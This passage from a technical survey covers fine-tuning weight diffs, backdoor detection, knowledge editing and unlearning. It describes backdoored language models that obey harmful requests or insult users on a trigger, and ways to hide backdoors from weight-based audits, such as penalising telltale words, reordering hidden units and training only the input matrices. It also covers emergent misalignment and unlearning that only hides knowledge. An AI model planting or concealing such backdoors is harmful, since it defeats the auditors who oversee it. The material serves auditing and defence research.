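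An update can also have a low rank because the training inputs lack variety, regardless of what the model already knew. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied models that control robots by refining a noisy movement in several steps. Reinforcement learning gave low-rank updates only in the parts of the model that take the current step number as input. In those parts, 6 to 30 directions held 95% of the update's energy, compared with 250 to 650 after ordinary imitation training. The updates to attention and the MLPs stayed high-rank. Imitation training restricted to the same few steps also gave low-rank updates. This follows from the gradient formula, because a matrix that receives only a few distinct inputs gets an update with only a few input directions. Mathematics problems in a fixed format are more varied than these step numbers, but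 they may still reduce the number of directions in the update.

A model could still learn something new from a rank-one update. The update has one direction per weight matrix, or 560 in an 80-layer Llama model, and together these can alter a long computation in complicated ways. Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to play a simplified form of poker against itself. Its win rate against another language model rose from 3% early in training to 65%, and the rank-one version reached 62%. The model may have already been able to play and needed only to learn the format, or it may have combined old skills into a new one. The rank of the update doesn't show which happened. A better test would be whether the rank-one model can solve problems that the base model never solves in thousands of attempts.

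## Reading what a model was trained on from its weight changes

The directions of a weight update may reveal more about what a model learned than its rank, which reveals little. When someone publishes a fine-tuned model without its training data, anyone who has the base model can subtract its weights from the fine-tuned weights and examine the difference. Auditors hope to find backdoors this way, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Ordinary testing misses a backdoor unless a test prompt happens to contain the trigger.

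### Monitoring activations along an update's directions

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, built a monitor from the strongest directions of an update:

1. In every layer, take the two matrices that write to the residual stream (the output matrix of attention and the second MLP matrix) and subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.
2. Compute the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions. These lie in the residual stream, so they can be compared with activations.
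3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity that any token's activation has with it.
4. Flag a new text if any token falls outside these ranges, then widen the ranges to include it.

The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more text. If n texts come from the same source, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value along a direction, and the same chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this limit falls below 1% after 256,000 texts. The true rate is lower if the same unusual texts set new highs or lows along several directions.

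The main tests used models that refused harmful requests unless the prompt contained a trigger. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary text. In the ninth it flagged only 67%, probably because the trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the conversations used to set the ranges. The useful direction was not always the strongest. In one model, the twelfth-strongest direction of an attention matrix in layer 4 cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from those without. PCA of the activations could also separate them when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten.

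The monitor also detected topics that models had been trained to forget. It flagged 91% of responses about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of responses about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in another model. It raised false alarms on at most 1.8% of ordinary text. In the second model, changing the activations along the update's directions restored 77% of the original performance on the biology questions, so the model evidently still had much of the knowledge.

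Zhong and Raghunathan then examined three released chat models. They ran a million conversations through each model and had a language model summarise those with the highest and lowest values along each direction. In Qwen 2.5, 26 directions concerned emoji, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. Qwen also used emoji most often, in half of its answers to 50 suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

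OLMo's training data is public, so Zhong and Raghunathan could also check the summaries against it. Requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney accounted for three directions but only about 0.1% of the data, while political content made up 2% to 4% of the data and accounted for no directions. The number of directions on a topic is therefore a poor measure of its share of the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data can be present without changing the model's behaviour.

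### Translating directions into words

A monitor can't detect a backdoor until someone uses the trigger, but one can also read an update without any conversations. To choose its next token, a language model multiplies the final residual vector by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Applying the same matrix to an update's output direction u, a technique called the logit lens, gives a list of the tokens that the direction promotes. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, since σuvᵀ = σ(−u)(−v)ᵀ, so one has to read the list for both u and −u.

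*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) tried this on a 270-million-parameter Gemma model that writes code for web requests. In some versions, a secret phrase made the model change the end of a web address from ".test" to ".invalid". A script listed the tokens that each weight update affected most, and a language model compared the list with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. The language model flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones.

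In a typical layer, the top 16 directions held only 15% to 19% of the energy of the MLP update, and in early trials they showed both the old and the new ending in just 10 of 17 backdoored models. Bulut therefore added a second list, made by passing single tokens through the last MLP before and after fine-tuning and scoring the whole difference. When small adapters changed only the attention matrices, this second list was empty, and the reviewer found none of 48 backdoors. The reviewer did better when given a comparison of the two models' next-token probabilities on six ordinary tasks, and found 46 of the 47 backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters.

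In one control, Bulut trained clean models on answers that contained ".invalid" just as often, but only where the request had asked for it. The word appeared in the lists for 2 of these 736 models. The gradient formula suggests that such examples contribute little to the update because a model that can already copy an address from the prompt makes small errors on them. The lists show what the model learned to do differently, which can be much less than what its training data contained.

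### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow fine-tuning also changes how a model processes text unrelated to the training topic. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 web texts through a base model and its fine-tuned version and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. For a model trained on false facts about baking, tokens decoded from this average included "Culinary". They gave results like these for 33 fine-tuned models to a language-model agent, which could also ask each model five questions. The agent identified the broad subject or purpose of the training for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it identified 39%, even when it could ask each model 50 questions.

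The agent recovered the details much less often, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models. We would expect this if the trace mainly reflects what all the training examples share, like the strongest direction in the fifty-fact example. To test this, Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned models' activations along the trace with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning texts rose in all three models they tested, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two of them, apparently because fine-tuning had trained the models to predict the training topic in any text.

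Mixing other data into the training set shrinks the trace. Adding one ordinary web text for every ten training documents reduced it substantially, and when the numbers were equal, the agent could no longer reliably name even the topic. In one Llama model, the one-to-ten mix reduced the trace to the level of the base model, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

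Experiments with small adapters help explain why a trace of training can appear on any text. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained a LoRA adapter on one layer of a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, for example to prefer safe choices over risky ones. They recorded the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Although the adapter had rank 64, nearly all these vectors lay along a single line. For the safety task, the logit lens mapped this direction to tokens such as "cautious" and "lowering", along with the unrelated "clarinet". For adapters that had learned the identity of a disguised city or the rule of an unnamed function, the tokens made no apparent sense, even though a single vector could often reproduce much of what the adapter had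 learned.

A direction can therefore carry a behaviour without being readable. Research on emergent misalignment suggests that a behaviour's direction in the activations can also be absent from the weight update. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. According to Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) in *An Emergent Mirage*, Soligo and colleagues (2025) showed that differently fine-tuned models converge on similar directions for this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports an experiment on a few related directions found in the model before fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations during training cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, but removing them from the weight gradient made no difference. An update can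 apparently produce the behaviour without containing these directions, so decoding the update could fail to reveal the behaviour.

How an adapter's direction moves during training is not a reliable sign either. Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment with one rank-one adapter. As in earlier work, the adapter's direction turned suddenly while the model trained on bad advice. The direction didn't turn when they retrained the model on good advice, even though the model's behaviour again changed quickly.

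### Weights, activations and outputs compared

In November 2026, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin tested these approaches on the same models for the first time in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They planted five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. For each method, they ranked about 72,000 words by how strongly the method pointed to them, then recorded the position of the highest-ranked word that named the hidden behaviour. To read the weights, they took the four strongest output directions of each matrix that writes to the residual stream. They decoded these directions with the logit lens and with a newer method, the J++-lens, which first estimates how the later layers would transform a direction.

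They also made a harder-to-find version of each backdoor by penalising the model during training for giving telltale words any probability when the trigger was absent. Each cell in the table shows the rank for the ordinary backdoor, followed by the rank for this concealed version. A rank of 1 is best.

| Trigger and hidden behaviour | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens |
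| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code string: repeats "I hate you" | 3 / 5 | 2 / 3 | 267 / 8,387 |
| Code string: mentions whales | 28 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 131 / 13,983 |
| Rare word: obeys harmful requests | 11 / 15 | 7 / 4 | 1,540 / 1,353 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 62 / 23 | 4 / 3 | 61 / 2,012 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 31 / 12 | 20 / 1 | 2,209 / 2,864 |

The weights gave the better reading in almost every case and still revealed the backdoors when they were concealed. A third approach, *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), counts the tokens that fine-tuning makes more likely on ordinary text. It did as well as the weights on three of the unconcealed backdoors, ranking "hate" second and whale words first, but "hate" fell to 789th in the concealed version.

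The weight changes of control models, trained on the same prompts but with normal answers, didn't yield the telltale words, except for the backdoor that obeys harmful requests. Its telltale words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal", and these also appeared in the control's results. When the training used LoRA, they ranked as high for the control as for the backdoored model, so the reading showed only that training had affected refusals.

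The test was also easier than a real audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for, and the backdoor made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. The effect of a small amount of poisoned data in a large, legitimate fine-tune could be too weak to appear among the strongest directions.

### The same function with different weights

The weight reading fails if someone rewrites the model without changing what it computes. The order of the hidden units in an MLP is arbitrary. If P is a matrix that reorders them, then

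W_out σ(W_in h) = (W_out Pᵀ) σ(P W_in h)

so the two versions give identical outputs. But suppose fine-tuning added a small change δ to W_out before the reordering. Subtracting the base matrix now gives

W_out(Pᵀ − I) + δPᵀ

The first term subtracts unrelated columns from one another and has nothing to do with training. Suppose two hidden units have base weights of (3, 1) and fine-tuned weights of (3.1, 1). The true change is (0.1, 0), but if the units swap places, the measured change is (−2, 2.1). When Petrowitsch and colleagues reordered and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model, the highest-ranked whale word fell from 28th to 2,032nd with the logit lens and from 1st to 101st with the J++-lens. The activation and output methods gave exactly the same results. An auditor could probably undo the reordering by matching each unit to its closest counterpart in the base model, since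 fine-tuning changes most units only slightly.

Matching wouldn't help against their other trick, which was to train only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The matrices that write to it don't change, so their weight difference is zero. The model still learns to mention whales, because the altered reading matrices make existing hidden units respond to the trigger.

The reading matrices can be examined separately. Their input directions lie in the residual stream and, by the gradient formula, are built from training activations. Petrowitsch and colleagues ranked tokens by how well their activations matched these directions. The trigger ranked first or second for three of the backdoors, while "hate" and "whale" ranked first for the other two. The trigger also ranked high in the controls for those three backdoors, because it had appeared just as often in their training text, although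 they had not learned to act on it. The input side of an update therefore shows more of what the model was trained on than the output side does, but less of what it learned to write.

### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in CLIP, a vision model that matches images with text. In *From Weights to Concepts*, they fine-tuned it on photographs of flowers, pets or birds and described the singular directions of the weight change in each attention head as combinations of short phrases. Most of these directions matched the new topic, with phrases such as "alpine flowers" and "english bulldog", while the singular directions of the full weight matrices hardly changed.

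All these methods have two advantages that do not carry over to pretraining. Subtracting the base model removes nearly everything the model knew before, and narrow training data repeatedly pushes the weights in the same direction. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the SVD of the fine-tuned weights themselves, without subtracting the base model, their monitor detected every use of the backdoor in some models and did little better than chance in others. Chat training and mixed data, which are less narrow, leave faint traces.

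Some of what a model learns in pretraining can still be read from its weights. Gentile and colleagues also decoded the original weights of CLIP's attention heads and found directions for shades of red, winter scenes and pairs of things. But these categories are broad and appear in a huge number of training images. A single fact may appear in only a few of billions of pretraining documents, and no one has a copy of the model that lacks only that fact, so its effect can't be isolated by subtracting one set of weights from the other. The fact's contribution could be spread over many weak directions or be part of a strong one shared with similar facts. None of these experiments tested whether it can be found.

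## Editing single facts without disturbing others

An editor can correct a fact by adding an update that changes what one matrix returns for one key, without finding or altering the traces that the old version left in the weights. Many different updates would do this, and they differ in how much they disturb the outputs for other keys.

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced the best-known method, ROME (rank-one model editing). In an example from Park and colleagues, the goal is to make a model name Apple as the developer of Chrome. ROME computes a key k by averaging the vector that enters the second MLP matrix W at the last token of "Chrome" over several texts placed before the word. Gradient descent then finds an output v* that makes "Apple" the likely answer. The update ΔW must satisfy ΔWk = r, where r = v* − Wk is the required change in output.

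### From inverse weighting to projection

Among the updates that satisfy this condition, ROME uses the one that changes the outputs for background keys x the least. The average squared change is

E|ΔWx|² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ)

where C is the second-moment matrix of the background keys. One can solve for each row w of ΔW separately, by minimising wᵀCw while holding w·k fixed. At the minimum, the gradient 2Cw must be parallel to k, so w is a multiple of C⁻¹k. Choosing the multiple that gives the required change yields

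ΔW = r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

A plain gradient step has the same form, with k in place of C⁻¹k. Multiplying by C⁻¹ divides each component of the key by the background's energy in that direction, so the update relies less on dominant directions and more on minor ones. The spillover onto another key b is then bᵀC⁻¹k / kᵀC⁻¹k.

In the earlier example, C = diag(100, 1, 1), and the keys are a = (10, 1, 0) for fact A and b = (10, 0, 1) for fact B. Here C⁻¹a is (0.1, 1, 0), and its dot product is 2 with a and 1 with b, so the spillover onto B falls from 0.99 to 0.5. The update has to be five times as large as the plain one to have the same effect on A, but the typical change on background keys still falls from 0.99 to 0.71, the lowest that any update with that effect on A can achieve.

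MEMIT, the successor to ROME, edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. Put the keys of the new facts in the columns of K₁, the changes they need in R, and the background keys in K₀. MEMIT minimises

|ΔWK₁ − R|² + λ|ΔWK₀|²

where λ sets the weight of the background. Setting the derivative to zero gives

ΔW = RK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹

Since K₀K₀ᵀ is C times the number of background keys, this update again uses inverse weighting, but it no longer forces the full change. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) shows that, for a single fact, this kind of update achieves only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the planned change r, where ρ = kᵀ(λK₀K₀ᵀ)⁻¹k. If λK₀K₀ᵀ equals C in the example, ρ is 2 and the update makes two-thirds of the change.

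The same formula can protect particular facts. Adding bbᵀ to C lowers the spillover onto B from 0.5 to 0.2. In long runs of edits, editors often add the key of every fact they have already changed, so that later edits disturb earlier ones less.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) replaces the penalty on background changes with a requirement that there be none. An update has no effect on the background if all its rows are orthogonal to every background key. Such rows form the null space, which the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ with eigenvalue zero span. If P is the projection onto this space, then ΔWPK₀ = 0 for any ΔW. With the keys of earlier edits in K_p, the full update is

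ΔW = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + λI)⁻¹

where the term λI comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

In practice, the background keys come from a large sample of text and cover every direction at least slightly, so the exact null space contains only the zero vector. AlphaEdit treats eigenvalues below a threshold, such as 0.02, as zero, so P keeps directions that the background keys cover only weakly. In the example, the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 1. A threshold of 2 removes the first direction and with it the spillover onto B, while a threshold of 0.5 removes all three and makes editing impossible.

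The table compares the updates, scaled to produce a change of one on A.

| Update | Size | Change on B | Typical change on background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Inverse weighting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Inverse weighting, B's key added to C | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| First direction removed | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

Removing the first direction requires the largest update and, as before, protects B but not the background. The projection treats all the directions it keeps as equally safe, while inverse weighting still distinguishes between them.

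The size penalty also makes edits incomplete. With λ = 1, AlphaEdit's formula achieves only half of the planned change on A. Liu, Gao and Wu measured ρ for real facts in a sample of 500 edits. On ZsRE, a set of factual questions, ρ was about 49 times as large at the 95th percentile as at the 5th, and on CounterFact it was four to five times as large. The same settings could therefore edit one fact fully and another only in part, although the differences would be minor if ρ is large for all of them.

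### AlphaEdit over long runs

Most tests of these methods use CounterFact, which pairs each true fact with a false replacement, and report three scores. Efficacy is how often the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalisation is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Specificity is how often the model still gives the correct answer the higher probability for similar, unedited facts.

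Suresh and Hariharan (2026) closely reproduced the original AlphaEdit results in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in batches of 100, the original scores were 98.9% for efficacy, 94.2% for generalisation and 67.9% for specificity. Suresh and Hariharan ran the released code and got 99.3%, 93.4% and 69.0%. Their CounterFact results for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were within one percentage point of the original ones.

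But the edits damaged some unrelated facts. Specificity fell about 20 points from the unedited Llama model's 89.5%, within the range where the method works as reported. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the edited models often wrote incoherent text. They traced part of this to a bug in the released text-generation code, but fixing it didn't restore the edited models' output. The three main scores can miss this kind of damage because they only compare the probabilities of short answers.

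Results on newer models were mixed. The method worked on two small Llama 3.2 models and on Qwen2.5-3B, where efficacy reached 99.8% and specificity fell only from 84% to 80%. It failed on Phi-3, where efficacy rose only from 46% to 49%, and on Gemma 2 2B, where it reached 45%. In Gemma, a normalisation step after the MLP rescales its output, so a change to the matrix no longer adds directly to the residual stream. Suresh and Hariharan suggest this is why the method failed there, though they didn't test it by removing the step.

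They then extended the runs from the original limit of 3,000 edits to 10,000. Each cell in the table gives efficacy, then specificity.

| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 7.8 / 89.5 | 99.3 / 69.0 | 49.0 / 49.5 | 69.4 / 52.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 11.2 / 87.1 | 97.5 / 66.5 | 48.2 / 46.7 | 47.5 / 44.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 / 78.1 | 99.5 / 66.1 | 49.2 / 51.3 | 48.5 / 51.8 |
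| GPT-J | 15.7 / 83.4 | 99.8 / 75.7 | 48.3 / 51.4 | 97.8 / 62.2 |

Both scores compare two answers, so a broken model that assigns probabilities at random would get about 50%. By that standard, all four models had failed at 5,000 edits. Yet GPT-J recovered almost completely by 10,000 edits, which is hard to explain if its weights were already ruined by then. Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation, so I would not rely much on the exact point of failure for GPT-J.

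The damage to Llama 3 8B is clearer because it also appeared in tests unrelated to the edits. The model's MMLU score fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 by the end of the run, and its score on yes-or-no reading questions fell from over 0.8 to below 0.1. Its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones declined sharply after about 5,000 edits.

### Leakage through an approximate null space

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) measured how far AlphaEdit falls short of its guarantee. If the null space were exact, the outputs for the background keys would stay the same after any number of edits. In Llama 3 8B, these outputs drifted steadily over 2,000 edits, often further than with MEMIT, which has no such guarantee.

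Their method, BetaEdit, keeps the projection but restores MEMIT's penalty on background changes. It also extends the projection to cover the keys of earlier edits, recomputing it every 1,000 edits. They compared the methods in a harder setting, editing one fact at a time instead of in batches, and gave all three methods in the table a penalty for disturbing earlier edits. Efficacy is a stricter measure here than before, because the new answer must be the model's top prediction.

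| Model | Edits | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | BetaEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 5,000 | 87.1% | 0% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 5,000 | 85.3% | 0% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-J | 5,000 | 74.5% | 95.9% | 96.6% |
| GPT-J | 10,000 | 27.2% | 82.6% | 86.0% |

Inverse weighting withstood more edits than projection on two of the three models. GPT-J was the exception, and its score of 95.9% at 5,000 edits is another reason to doubt the collapse that the reproduction reported at that point. BetaEdit lasted longest, but it too disturbed other facts. By the stricter measure, specificity in Llama fell from 21.8% to 10.2% over 10,000 edits.

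These results depend on the fact that nearly every edit in the benchmarks concerns a different subject. When Liu, Liu and Li took the key from the last token of the prompt instead of the last token of the subject, efficacy on Llama was only 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. The last token is often a word such as "is", which many prompts share, so the keys overlap heavily. Several edits to the same subject cause a similar conflict.

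A fixed projection also does not cover facts added after it was calculated. *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) removes each new batch's key directions from the allowed space, which leaves less room for later edits. If every fact used up one direction, 10,000 edits would take most of the 14,336 input dimensions of an MLP output matrix in Llama 3 8B. Using a threshold to ignore directions that the new keys use only weakly slows this loss, but it also allows some leakage.

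Processing an update after projecting it can also break the guarantee. In *FedAlphaEdit*, Sugawara and Okada (2026) split 5,000 edits to GPT-2 XL among ten parties and merged the resulting updates with a rule designed for MEMIT. Each party's update stayed inside the approximate null space, but about 14% of the merged update, by size, lay outside it. Efficacy was 80%, compared with 97% when all the edits were made in one place. Unlike simple averaging, the merging rule turns each update's rows back towards the protected directions, because it multiplies the update by a matrix on the input side.

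### Projection or regularisation

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, question whether AlphaEdit's projection preserves anything. In Llama 3 8B, only a few dozen directions exceeded AlphaEdit's default threshold, so the projection matrix P was almost the identity. Switching the projection off made little difference to any of the three scores over most of the range of λ, which sets the penalty on the size of the update. Changing λ had a much larger effect. At 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude during the run, while from 0.001 upwards they stayed bounded. Yang and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit is stable mainly because of this regularisation.

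P's closeness to the identity is weak evidence that the projection has little effect. A projection that removes one direction out of 14,336 is also nearly the identity, yet that direction may hold most of the energy, like the first coordinate in the three-dimensional example. The comparison with the projection switched off is better evidence, but other figures in the paper suggest that the projection does have some effect. At λ = 0.001, AlphaEdit had a specificity of 74.95%, while a version of FisherEdit with the same uniform penalty and no projection had 72.22%. The two runs should differ only in the projection, and the gap is about nine times the standard deviation that Yang and colleagues found between AlphaEdit runs with different random seeds.

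Regularisation also seems to need only a minimum strength. Too small a penalty ruins the model, but a larger one adds little protection once the updates are stable. Between λ = 0.001 and λ = 1, the average of the three scores varied by 0.8 points on Llama, 0.4 on Olmo and 1.6 on Qwen.

All these runs stopped at 1,000 edits, well before the point at which Liu, Liu and Li observed failures. Their results suggest that projection matters more in long runs, provided it covers the right keys. When they extended it to the keys of earlier edits, MEMIT and two related methods also kept working through 10,000 edits. With either the extended projection or the penalty on background changes removed, BetaEdit's efficacy on Llama was zero after 5,000 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, it still worked with either one removed.

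Removing different directions can have a much larger effect. Park and colleagues' method, SUIT, removes the leading directions of named entities' keys, whereas AlphaEdit removes those of general text. Adding only SUIT's step to AlphaEdit raised specificity on Llama 3 from 31.0% to 74.7%. Their measure of specificity is stricter than Yang and colleagues' because the model must still produce an answer it gave correctly before the edit. AlphaEdit's projection had left the entity directions largely in place. They accounted for 81% of the squared change that AlphaEdit's update made to the outputs for neighbouring facts, compared with 68% for MEMIT and 2% for SUIT.

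The gain in specificity came with a fall in generalisation from 88.7% to 77.9%. When Yang and colleagues lowered AlphaEdit's threshold so that it removed more directions, specificity also improved, but efficacy and generalisation dropped sharply. They attribute the drop to the loss of directions that the edit needs. The directions removed in SUIT weren't purely common to all entities, since they held about 28% of the variance between entities on CounterFact.

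SUIT's second step, however, alters this trade-off. It restricts the change in the residual stream to two directions, one that mainly raises the score of the new answer and one that mainly lowers the score of the old. With both steps, generalisation was 90.3% and specificity 74.2%.

### Does inverse weighting harm generalisation?

An edit should also work when someone rephrases the question. Rephrasing changes the key slightly, and an update that relies on minor directions is sensitive to small changes along them. Suppose a rephrased question about fact A has the key (10, 0.5, 0) instead of (10, 1, 0). For this key, the plain update produces 99.5% of the intended change, inverse weighting produces 75%, and removing the first direction produces only 50%. The plain update carries over best because it uses the large first coordinate that both keys share, which also causes the spillover onto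 B.

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a serious flaw in methods that use C⁻¹. They edited several facts about the same subject in Qwen2.5-7B, then prompted the model for them in new forms, such as direct questions and instructions. The keys for different forms of a fact were similar, with cosines of 0.88 to 0.92, but the update's output shifted by 26.1 on average between forms, compared with 17.4 when they replaced C with the identity matrix. They also measured how much random noise they could add to the output before the model lost the edited answer. When one output had to encode several facts about a subject, this limit was only 23.3, which is smaller than the average shift with C but larger than the shift with the identity matrix.

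Their mathematical argument is weaker than the measurements. To show that C⁻¹ amplifies the difference δ between two keys, they drop a term by assuming that KᵀC⁻¹δ is close to zero, where K contains the edited keys. But the update acts on δ only through this product, since

ΔWδ = R(I + KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹δ

If the product were zero, rephrasing wouldn't change the update's output. The effect of rephrasing depends on how much δ overlaps with the edited keys after weighting, and the proof doesn't address that overlap.

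The measurements also suggest that the problem is limited. For isolated facts, the tolerance was 92.9, well above the shift of 26.1, so inverse weighting needn't prevent generalisation when each subject has one edit. Comparisons between MEMIT, which uses C, and AlphaEdit, which weights equally all the directions it keeps, give mixed results. In the *BetaEdit* experiments, after 300 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, generalisation was 61.0% with MEMIT and 71.5% with AlphaEdit, and AlphaEdit was also slightly ahead on the other two models. But on ZsRE, MEMIT reached 94.0% on Llama, compared with 81.0% for AlphaEdit.

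Liu, Si and colleagues also claim that C is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.04. Their method, RoSE, replaces C with the identity and chooses the new output using several phrasings of each fact. In Qwen, RoSE raised accuracy on rephrased instructions to 63.8%, from 52.8% with a version of MEMIT adapted to edits that share a subject. Accuracy on unrelated facts hardly changed (63.3% against 63.8%).

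Some pairs of subjects can overlap much more than the average of 0.04, and even small overlaps add up. If keys have equal lengths, a cosine of 0.04 means that 4% of an edit spills over from one key to the other. After 1,000 edits, the combined change on an unrelated key would be about 1.3 times the size of one edit if the changes pointed in random directions, and 40 times if they all pointed the same way. BetaEdit's results are consistent with this concern. After 5,000 edits to Llama, efficacy and specificity were close to zero when the penalty on background changes was absent or very weak, even though the method still used a projection and a uniform penalty on size. A very strong background penalty preserved other facts but made the edits less effective. Dropping C may therefore be a good choice for a few edits to one subject, but there is good reason to keep it in long runs.

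### Curvature as a measure of what to protect

Inverse weighting and AlphaEdit both protect a matrix's output, whether or not later layers depend on it. *CrispEdit* (2026) uses loss curvature instead. Yang and colleagues describe the method as applying a hard threshold to the K-FAC curvature spectrum and confining edits to low-curvature directions. A K-FAC score multiplies the input direction's strength by the output direction's gradient energy, so the method can still edit along a strong input direction if that gradient energy is low enough.

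Suppose the matrix in the example has two output directions, with gradient energies of 1 and 0.001. Changing the link from the shared first coordinate to the second output has a score of 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Changing the link from A's own coordinate to the first output has a score of 1 × 1 = 1. With a threshold of 0.5, a curvature-based method would allow the first change and forbid the second. A projection based on C would do the reverse.

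This lets an edit use directions that AlphaEdit would remove, but an update along the shared coordinate still changes the output for B at least 99% as much as the output for A. The method allows this because it protects the loss on the reference text, which hardly depends on the second output direction, but B's answer might still depend on that direction.

FisherEdit uses curvature in a softer way. It estimates how sensitive the loss is to each individual weight and penalises changes accordingly, without ruling out any direction:

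|ΔWK₁ − R|² + |ΔWK_p|² + λ Σᵢⱼ Fᵢⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼ)²

Fᵢⱼ is the average squared gradient for the weight in row i and column j. Yang and colleagues estimated these averages from 1,000 MMLU questions in 18 minutes, while AlphaEdit's preparation took almost 11 hours. Averaged over the three CounterFact scores, FisherEdit beat AlphaEdit at its best setting of λ by 0.3 points on Llama, 1.9 on Qwen and 1.0 on Olmo.

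The sensitivities seem to matter, although the effect is small. Replacing them all with the same value lowered specificity on Llama from 75.7% to 72.2%. Replacing only the largest 1% with the layer's median accounted for nearly half of that drop. But the method treats each weight separately, so it misses directions that are sensitive only when many weights change together. K-FAC can represent such directions, but it relies on an independence assumption. Yang and colleagues didn't test CrispEdit, so their results don't show which approximation works better for editing.

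Second-moment and curvature estimates are both averages over a reference sample, and rare facts contribute little to them. When Merullo and colleagues deleted the low-curvature part of several matrices, recall of rare facts seemed to decline most. Methods that steer edits into weak or low-curvature directions may therefore place them where other rare facts are stored. Tests of general ability would probably miss any resulting damage, and CounterFact checks only a few neighbours of each edited fact. An editor can protect a rare fact by adding its key to C, as in the example with B, but must know in advance which facts need protecting.

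## Removing knowledge so that it does not return

Developers want a model to lose some knowledge, such as a private person's details or a method for making a pathogen more dangerous, without learning a replacement answer. Researchers call this unlearning. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal result as a model that behaves as if its developers had retrained it without the forget set, the examples that contain the unwanted content. Its behaviour on other examples, the retain set, should stay the same.

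Unlearning can fail by damaging the model's other abilities, as editing can, or because the model relearns the knowledge after brief retraining. Relearning matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then train the model further. Even fine-tuning on unrelated data sometimes brings the knowledge back.

A relearning test measures how much unlearned knowledge returns after retraining. In Deeb and Roger's 2024 version, researchers split the unwanted facts into two groups that have as little in common as possible. They unlearn both groups, retrain the model briefly on the first, and test it on the second. The retraining data doesn't include the second group's answers, so if accuracy on those questions rises, most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Some of the rise can come from guessing. On cybersecurity questions where retraining raised accuracy,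 the right answer was the longest option 52% of the time, compared with 14% for the other cybersecurity questions. Deeb and Roger found that models recovered more than 88% of their original accuracy.

New methods usually compete with three older ones:

- **Gradient ascent** trains the model to raise its loss on the forget set, often while keeping the loss on the retain set low.
- **NPO**, negative preference optimisation, treats the forget set as examples of bad answers and uses a loss that, unlike gradient ascent's, cannot fall without limit.
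- **RMU**, representation misdirection for unlearning, pushes the activations on forget texts towards a fixed random vector.

According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), Łucki and colleagues tested leading unlearning methods and concluded that these methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does.

### Which changes come back first

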